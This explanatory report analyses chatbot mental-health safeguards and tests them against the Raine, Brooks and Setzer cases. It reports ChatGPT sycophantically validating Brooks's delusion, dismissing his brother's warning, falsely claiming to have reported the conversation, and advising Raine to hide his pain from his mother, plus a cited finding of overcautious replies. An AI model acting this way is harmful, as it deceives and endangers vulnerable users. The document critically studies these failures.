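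Chatbots can also give a correct hotline number late. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a specific number to call. Claude and a Character.AI chatbot gave theirs two messages after the user indicated suicidal thoughts, and neither included a link to start the call. Gemini mentioned the US hotline several times.

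A chatbot's design can delay users' access to help. Character.AI works with ThroughLine and Koko to offer mental health resources, but a reporter for Crisis Now needed several clicks to reach the resources. She also found that ChatGPT's voice mode gave none in a test where the text version did.

Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. A wrong phone number is also relatively easy to fix, because a developer can store verified numbers by country and have ordinary software display them instead of relying on the model's recall. Deciding when to display them is harder. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes chatbots that sometimes showed crisis resources to people at lower risk but missed more obvious cases of high risk. Newer products aren't always better. The share of replies naming a hotline fell when the Youth AI Safety Institute repeated its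 tests after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

### Whether people call, and whether calling helps

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that hotlines reduce immediate risk for the people who contact them. Getting people to make contact is much harder. In studies the paper cites, search-engine referrals did little to increase helpline use, and few people used a hotline that appeared without any connection to what they were doing.

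Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. More than half (28) had never tried a helpline. Only three of the 25 who had tried one said they would often or always be likely to use one in a crisis. About a third of respondents turned to AI because they had no access to a professional or peer at the time, and another third because they feared being judged. Some of those without access had a regular therapist, who was presumably unavailable then.

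The survey included only people who had used AI in a crisis, and they are probably more likely than the general population to avoid helplines. Only four respondents described having active suicidal thoughts when they turned to the chatbot. The answers are still useful because chatbots have to persuade people who use AI in a crisis to accept referrals.

In August 2025, OpenAI promised one-click access to emergency services and said it was exploring one-click messages to friends and relatives, with suggested wording. A button saves the user from looking up and dialing a number, but it doesn't address the fear of being judged. Suggested wording might help someone who doesn't know how to begin.

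A chatbot has an advantage over a search engine here because it can ask what is stopping the user from calling. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health experts and concluded that a chatbot should reduce any intention to do harm and make the user more ready to take a positive step, such as talking to someone. In Rottenberg's case, ChatGPT might have helped her draft two sentences to read aloud at her next therapy session.

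Few chatbots seem to work this way. One study covered by *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found evidence-based suicide prevention content in only 4% of chatbots' replies to questions about suicide. The reviewers suggest developers may have made their chatbots too cautious. A chatbot that only gives a hotline number avoids the worst replies, but it misses a chance to help a user who chose to talk to it.

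The user may also need something to do while no helper is available. Ajmani and colleagues describe a short self-help exercise that researchers offered on Tumblr to people who searched for terms related to self-harm or suicide. It reduced self-hate, a less important outcome than fewer suicide attempts.

A chatbot company could test its referrals fairly cheaply by randomly varying the wording and counting how many people tap the link to call. A tap doesn't prove that the user talked to a counsellor, but it is better evidence than the user's word. ChatGPT had only the user's word when a simulated user said he was calling 988.

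### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. It gives adults something like the alerts that parents can receive about a linked teenager, except that the user chooses who gets them. OpenAI describes these steps:

1. The user nominates one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. If the person declines or doesn't answer, the user can choose someone else.
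3. Automated systems look for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. When they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short alert by email, text message or notification in the app.

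The alert gives the general reason for concern but no chat details or transcripts. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample saying that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern and asking the contact to reach out. In May, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the help page now mentions only suicide.

Trusted contacts who don't know what to do can follow OpenAI's guidance. *Being someone's trusted contact* advises finding a private moment, listening, and asking plainly whether the person is thinking of suicide, and notes that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. If the contact can't reach the person, OpenAI suggests trying another way to reach them or contacting another trusted person, and calling emergency services if the danger may be immediate.

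ChatGPT always warns the user before a reviewer reads the conversation. The warning is fair to the user and may prompt them to call their trusted contact, but it also gives someone who doesn't want to be stopped a reason to close the app or write somewhere else.

The one-hour aim covers only the review. Suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., according to research cited by Ajmani and colleagues, and an alert that arrives at 2 a.m. may go unread until morning. OpenAI strongly recommends adding a phone number for the contact but requires only an email address, and an email is less likely than a text message to wake someone. OpenAI says that the feature is not an emergency service and that users shouldn't rely on it alone.

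Trusted Contact might have helped Rottenberg in early November, when her parents did not yet know she was suicidal. It would have helped less after December. An alert without details would have told them that she had discussed suicide, which they already knew from her, and they could have taken it as part of the crisis she had described as passing. The alert protects the user's privacy by leaving out how serious the situation is. OpenAI could let users agree in advance to share one more fact, such as whether they had mentioned a date.

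### How many people use Trusted Contact

OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but didn't say how many people had signed up or how often it had sent alerts. Without those figures, or any data on what happened after an alert, outsiders can't judge whether the feature prevents deaths.

The feature is easy to miss. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked her editor and several other ChatGPT users, and none of them had been told about it by the app. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When Chatterjee asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

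A user already in crisis may not want to name a trusted contact. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. Naming a contact means asking someone to carry part of that burden. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer that OpenAI offer the trusted-contact feature to all users before any emergency.

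People with experience of suicidal thoughts seem to agree. Whiteside's organisation ran focus groups with members of its support groups, who wanted to be able to name a trusted contact while thinking clearly. But these members had already learned to accept help from others, so they are more likely to use the feature than someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI could ask every adult to name a contact when opening an account, as a doctor's surgery asks for an emergency contact. Many would skip the question, but they would learn that the feature exists. This wouldn't solve two problems that Wilcox points out: a user can switch to an account with no contact, and a friend who declines the invitation may add to the user's distress.

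### Calling the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report imminent threats to other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains OpenAI's rules on violence in more detail and says the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it describes offering crisis resources, encouraging them to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help. It announces no change to the 2025 policy on self-harm.

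Reiley asks whether ChatGPT should have reported her daughter's danger to someone who could intervene. The rules that limit therapists' confidentiality when a life is at risk are an obvious precedent. But a therapist can question the patient before deciding, while OpenAI's reviewers have only the conversation, which might be a draft of a novel. Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when real emergencies are rare. A police visit could frighten someone who is in no danger, or seem to confirm a man's paranoid delusion that he is being watched.

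The other objection is that users would stop confiding in the chatbot. Rottenberg may have hidden her thoughts from her therapist for fear of being committed, and she might have hidden them from ChatGPT too if it could call the police. That would matter less if confiding rarely led to help. Suppose 1,000 people in real danger confide in a chatbot that only gives advice, and 100 of them then contact a helper. The company then announces that it will call emergency services. If 700 people stop confiding and responders reach 80% of the other 300, 240 people see a helper, up from 100.

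With these invented numbers, more people get contact under the stricter policy, even though most have gone silent. But if only one alarm in ten is correct, responders also visit 2,700 people who are in no danger. The 700 who went silent include some people the chatbot would otherwise have persuaded to seek help. A police visit may also do less good than a call the person chose to make, or may do harm. The case for calling the police therefore depends mostly on how accurate the alarms are and what happens during the visit. OpenAI has not published evidence on either.

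Alerting a trusted contact avoids much of this difficulty. A user's sister, for example, can phone him first, and she knows whether he writes crime novels. If she thinks he is in immediate danger, she can call an ambulance and give the crew his address. For users who have named a contact, alerting that person is a better first step than a police visit. For everyone else, OpenAI's policy leaves the decision with the person in crisis, so it will miss some emergencies.

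### Handing over to a clinician

Wilcox would go further than an alert and have a trained person join the chat. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering something similar, a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute, but warned that this would take time. It has since built Trusted Contact, which alerts a friend. OpenAI's February 2026 update on mental health and its May announcement of Trusted Contact don't mention the network, even to say that it has been dropped.

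*Persuasive chatbot-based interventions for depression* describes VickyBot, which alerts its research team when a user reports suicidal thoughts and gives the user emergency numbers and the locations of nearby hospitals. Another chatbot, Tess, gives crisis numbers and encourages the user to end the chat and seek professional help. Some commercial chatbots offer immediate support from mental health professionals, but usually for a fee and not to everyone, according to *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*.

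A research team can watch over the participants in a study, but this is much harder with as many users as ChatGPT has. OpenAI's estimate implies that, out of a billion users, 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. A half-hour conversation with each would take 750,000 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 19,000 clinicians, before counting false alarms. Restricting the service to the 1% at highest risk would reduce the number to about 190, which a large company could afford, but the clinicians would still have to cover the whole night and many languages.

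A handover to a clinician would suit people who turn to a chatbot because no professional is available when they need one. It might not have suited Rottenberg, who had a therapist but hid her thoughts from the therapist. A new clinician could have helped only if Rottenberg had talked honestly or let ChatGPT share what she had already written.

### What escalation depends on

Escalation is based on the assumption that a user comes to harm because people who could help don't know about the danger or because the user can't reach them. It also requires software to recognise the danger and a person to be free to respond. A phone number appears in or beside the chatbot's reply and an alert is sent outside the conversation, but neither changes what the model has learned.

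Hotline numbers are also available to more users than Trusted Contact. ChatGPT can show a hotline number to any user it detects is in danger, even one who has never opened the settings. Trusted Contact covers only adults with personal accounts who have named a contact who accepted. It excludes shared workspaces, so it doesn't protect an employee who confides in ChatGPT through an account their employer provides.

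Escalation, like parental supervision, can save a life whatever caused the chatbot to answer badly. But even a perfect escalation system would not fix that cause, and the user may read the harmful part of a reply before help arrives. Axios reported that Transluce found helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appearing in the same response. A model may tell a user to seek support and still help with a farewell note. That is better than only helping with the note, but a company that counts only referrals would score the reply as a success.

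Like parental alerts, Trusted Contact doesn't cover delusions without suicidal thoughts. A man who enjoys decoding messages he believes are hidden in number plates doesn't think he needs a crisis line either. OpenAI could let him agree, while he is well, to alerts about sleeplessness and increasingly strange beliefs. If he had chosen his sister as his contact, she might then hear early enough to get him to a doctor. The threshold for alerts would be hard to set, because most people with odd theories are in no danger, and he might remove his sister as his contact if he came to believe she was part of a plot.

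## Three documented cases tested against the safeguards

Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine died before any of the 2025 safeguards existed, and Allan Brooks's delusional spiral began in the month after the first one, the GPT-4o rollback. Any judgement about what the later safeguards would have done for them is therefore counterfactual, and rests on partial records, mostly released by one side. Raine's parents and their lawyers chose which of his messages to publish, and the Setzer case settled before a trial could produce more evidence. Brooks's record is the fullest, because a former OpenAI researcher studied his whole conversation.

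These three cases can't show how common each cause is. They became public because people were seriously harmed, whereas a safeguard that works, as when a teenager calls a crisis line at a chatbot's suggestion, doesn't lead to a lawsuit. But a user's age and the date of a conversation are enough to show that some safeguards could not have applied.

### Adam Raine

Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT regularly for about seven months. His parents give this account in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*:

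- September 2024: He starts using ChatGPT for schoolwork.
- December 2024: He writes that it calms him to know he could end his life. ChatGPT replies that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".
- March 2025: He spends an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT and tells it about several suicide attempts. He writes that nobody else knows about them.
- 27 March: After he describes a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT calls it "honestly wise" not to open up to her about his pain. Minutes later, he writes that he wants someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him. ChatGPT asks him not to leave it out.
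- 11 April: He dies by suicide, hours after a conversation in which ChatGPT treated his wish to die as understandable.

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's further claim that he described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that the company blamed "misuse" of ChatGPT.

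The suit's current status is harder to establish. Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, included the suit in a May description of its cases against AI companies, and reports of a verdict or settlement are hard to find.

The two sides' accounts of the conversations are compatible, since ChatGPT could have referred Raine to help 100 times and still told him to keep things from his mother. The published excerpts don't show the balance of helpful and harmful replies, because his parents' lawyers quote the harmful ones at length but at one point reduce a better one to a bracketed note that ChatGPT "initially resists, providing crisis resources". OpenAI's count of referrals doesn't resolve the problem either, because repeated referrals don't undo advice to hide the danger from a parent. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts help explain why he was in danger, but not why ChatGPT gave him that advice.

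Poor guidance is one cause that the record supports. The Raines allege that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm. The new rules required ChatGPT to give users space to feel "heard and understood", never to "change or quit the conversation", and not to encourage self-harm. The Raines call these instructions contradictory, which seems too strong, because a crisis counsellor also stays in the conversation without endorsing suicide. ChatGPT seems to have lacked guidance on what to say while it stayed, especially when a teenager was deciding whether to tell his family.

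Long conversations probably contributed too. According to the complaint, OpenAI tested how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions, and the model scored 100% on single messages but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The tests may have differed in difficulty, so length may not explain the whole drop.

Failure to recognise distress explains less of this case. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. If that is right, the software detected the danger but no effective intervention followed. Yet it scored the last photograph he sent at 0% for self-harm risk.

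The router added later has to recognise each dangerous message as it arrives, so it might have switched models many times in March and still missed the final photograph. A parental alert, also a later safeguard, needs only one confirmed warning and could have come weeks before the photograph.

The pattern of flags would also have made a false alarm less likely. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. Someone who sends 300 messages a day, roughly Raine's alleged rate by April, would receive about two false flags a week, far below 20. A novelist working on a book about suicide could still reach 20, which is one reason to have a person review the case.

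A parental alert is therefore the safeguard most likely to have changed the outcome, but only if his account had been linked to a parent's. He might have refused or ended the link by March, but he would have had little reason to in September, when he was asking about geometry. The complaint describes him trying to get his mother to notice that something was wrong, so an alert would have told her what he partly wanted her to know. OpenAI's claim that he had already reached out to people weakens this argument somewhat, though what he told them may have been much less alarming than what he told ChatGPT.

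Retraining would probably have improved the replies. A model that followed OpenAI's October 2025 guidance should have encouraged him to talk to his mother or another adult. It might not have done so consistently over months of conversation, and he might not have taken the advice. Safety summaries could also have helped, since the warning signs were spread across those months.

The rollback could not have helped him, because it began 17 days after his death. His December conversation also came well before the late-March version that OpenAI restored.

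### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a business owner in Ontario, had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for things like emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi for his son, according to CP24 (2025). The conversation moved on to physics and then cryptography. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Brooks alleges that ChatGPT called his remarks "incredibly insightful", named his theory "chronoarithmics" and told him the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments.

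He spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. With its help, he sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. When nobody replied, ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him. He finally described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to 0%. By 24 May he no longer believed in them.

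Brooks sued in November 2025. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

He had questioned ChatGPT more than 50 times, so a warning banner could hardly have made him more sceptical. His questions didn't help because he was putting them to the source of the error. Suppose ChatGPT would have reassured him 98% of the time if the theory were sound and 95% of the time if it were nonsense. Ten reassurances should then multiply the odds that the theory was sound by only about 1.4. If he assumed that ChatGPT would reassure him about nonsense only half the time, the same ten replies would multiply those odds by more than 800. These percentages are invented, but they show how a careful person can go wrong by checking repeatedly.

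On 19 May, Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was experiencing "some sort of mania". The reply listed the signs that would worry an outsider, including days of barely sleeping, but then explained away his brother's concern and assured Brooks that he was neither manic nor delusional. ChatGPT had the relevant facts and used them to defend the delusion, so recognition was not the main problem in that exchange. The reply suggests sycophancy, poor guidance or both.

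The contrast with Gemini is evidence that the accumulated conversation was another cause. Transluce's tests suggest that Google's models of that period weren't generally better than GPT-4o at this, but the Gemini conversation didn't follow three weeks of praise for the theory. One exchange can't show how much the fresh start mattered, and Brooks may also have put the question more neutrally. Stored memories may have contributed to ChatGPT's responses, as he alleges, but his account doesn't separate their effect from that of the long conversation.

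Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, published an analysis of the transcript in October 2025. He used classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had released, according to Futurism. Brooks's suit says that in one conversation with more than 200 ChatGPT messages, the classifiers flagged 83% of those messages for "over-validation", more than 85% for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that the user was unique.

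These rates are hard to interpret without the rates for ordinary conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* also found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but everyone in its sample had been harmed too. Still, a noisy classifier can be useful over a whole conversation. If it flagged 40% of messages in a typical chat, it would flag about 80 in 200, compared with 166 at Brooks's rate. Some harmless chats would also score highly, such as those in which someone wants encouragement with a wedding speech.

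This kind of detector has an advantage over the router, which looked for distress in the user. OpenAI could have seen that its chatbot was agreeing with nearly everything without working out whether Brooks was ill or his mathematics was sound. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had such classifiers but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system.

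Adler also found that human help had failed. Once Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no ability to do. The claims were so convincing that Adler asked the company whether it had added this ability. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm, and they sent largely generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI responded to Adler's findings by pointing to better answers for people in distress, referrals to professionals and break reminders. Those changes would not by themselves lead a support worker to recognise a message like his.

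Retraining would probably have helped Brooks more than the other later safeguards. A model that followed the October 2025 guidance should have taken his brother's concern seriously. It is less certain that it would have challenged Brooks in the first week, when he was asking about numbers out of curiosity. Routing might have worked on 19 May, when his message mentioned mania, but by then he had been warning government agencies about his discovery. The rollback had already happened, so his case is fairly direct evidence that the restored model could still sustain a severe spiral.

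Most of the other safeguards did not cover someone like him. He was an adult, so parental controls and age limits did not apply. He wasn't suicidal, as far as the record shows, so neither a Trusted Contact alert nor a safety summary would have applied. Break reminders would have appeared often during his 14-hour days, but when he told ChatGPT he was obsessed, it praised the obsession. Adler recommends nudging users to end long sessions and start fresh chats, which the Gemini exchange suggests may be more promising than a break after which the user resumes the same conversation.

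### Sewell Setzer III

The Setzer case is much less well documented. He downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, according to Legal Newsline, and became attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones*. Fortune (2026) describes the conversations as sexualised. He died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the chatbot had pushed him to kill himself.

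In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune reports that the companies admitted no liability in the filings, and the Associated Press (2026) reports that the filings did not disclose the terms.

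JURIST reports that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, so his vulnerability was probably one cause of the danger. The allegations suggest that another was a product built around relationships with characters. But the public record doesn't show whether the character answered as it did because of its training, the instructions written for it or months of role-play.

That uncertainty favours Character.AI's 2025 restriction, which would have worked without resolving it. If the restriction had existed in April 2023 and the company had known his age, he could not have formed this attachment through open-ended chat on its platform. Introduced in early 2024, it would have taken away a character he already depended on. The gradual reduction in chat time might have softened that loss, but it could still have been dangerous for a boy in his condition.

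Retraining the character would have changed its behaviour without ending the relationship. The company could have trained it to refuse sexual role-play with a child, drop the role at any mention of suicide, and urge him to talk to his mother. Unlike the restriction, this could have protected him even if he had entered a false birth date, provided the rules on suicide and dependence applied to every user. But it is difficult for a character to tell a real wish to die from a line in a story, and even if it did this well, it might have remained the centre of his life.

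The better choice depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose the company had an 80% chance of identifying him as a minor, and he then had a 50% chance of moving to an equally harmful app. The restriction would have had a 40% chance of protecting him, so retraining would have been better only if it had more than a 40% chance of making the character safe for him. If retraining also had a 40% chance, doing both would have raised the chance of protecting him only to 48%, because retraining one company's characters wouldn't have protected him if he had moved to another company's app.

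### Each safeguard in each case

In the Setzer case, the entries on OpenAI's safeguards assume that Character.AI had adopted similar ones. All the entries assume that the safeguard was in place early enough to apply, except those for the rollback, which had a fixed date.

| Safeguard | Raine | Brooks | Setzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | No, he had already died | No, his spiral came afterwards | No known faulty update to reverse |
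| Retraining | Probably better replies | Probably better replies, especially on 19 May | Probably better replies, but the attachment might remain |
| Routing | If it detected each dangerous message | Perhaps on 19 May, but not during the early mathematics | If it could tell distress from role-play |
| Safety summaries | If software detected the risk in earlier chats | No, they don't cover delusions | If software detected the risk in earlier chats |
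| Break reminders | Unlikely to matter | Unlikely to matter | Unlikely to matter |
| Parental alerts | If linked, detected and read in time | No, he was an adult | If linked, detected and read in time |
| End to open-ended chat for minors | No, ChatGPT never adopted it | No, he was an adult | Yes on Character.AI, if it knew his age |
| Trusted Contact | No, it is for adults | No, he wasn't suicidal | No, it is for adults |

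Researchers could test some of the entries on retraining. They could stop Brooks's conversation at his message about his brother, have a current model write the next reply several hundred times, and count how many replies treat the warning as serious. Raine's conversations would be harder to use because only excerpts are public. The test would also measure only the reply, not its effect on Brooks, who had already heard the same concern from his brother and carried on.
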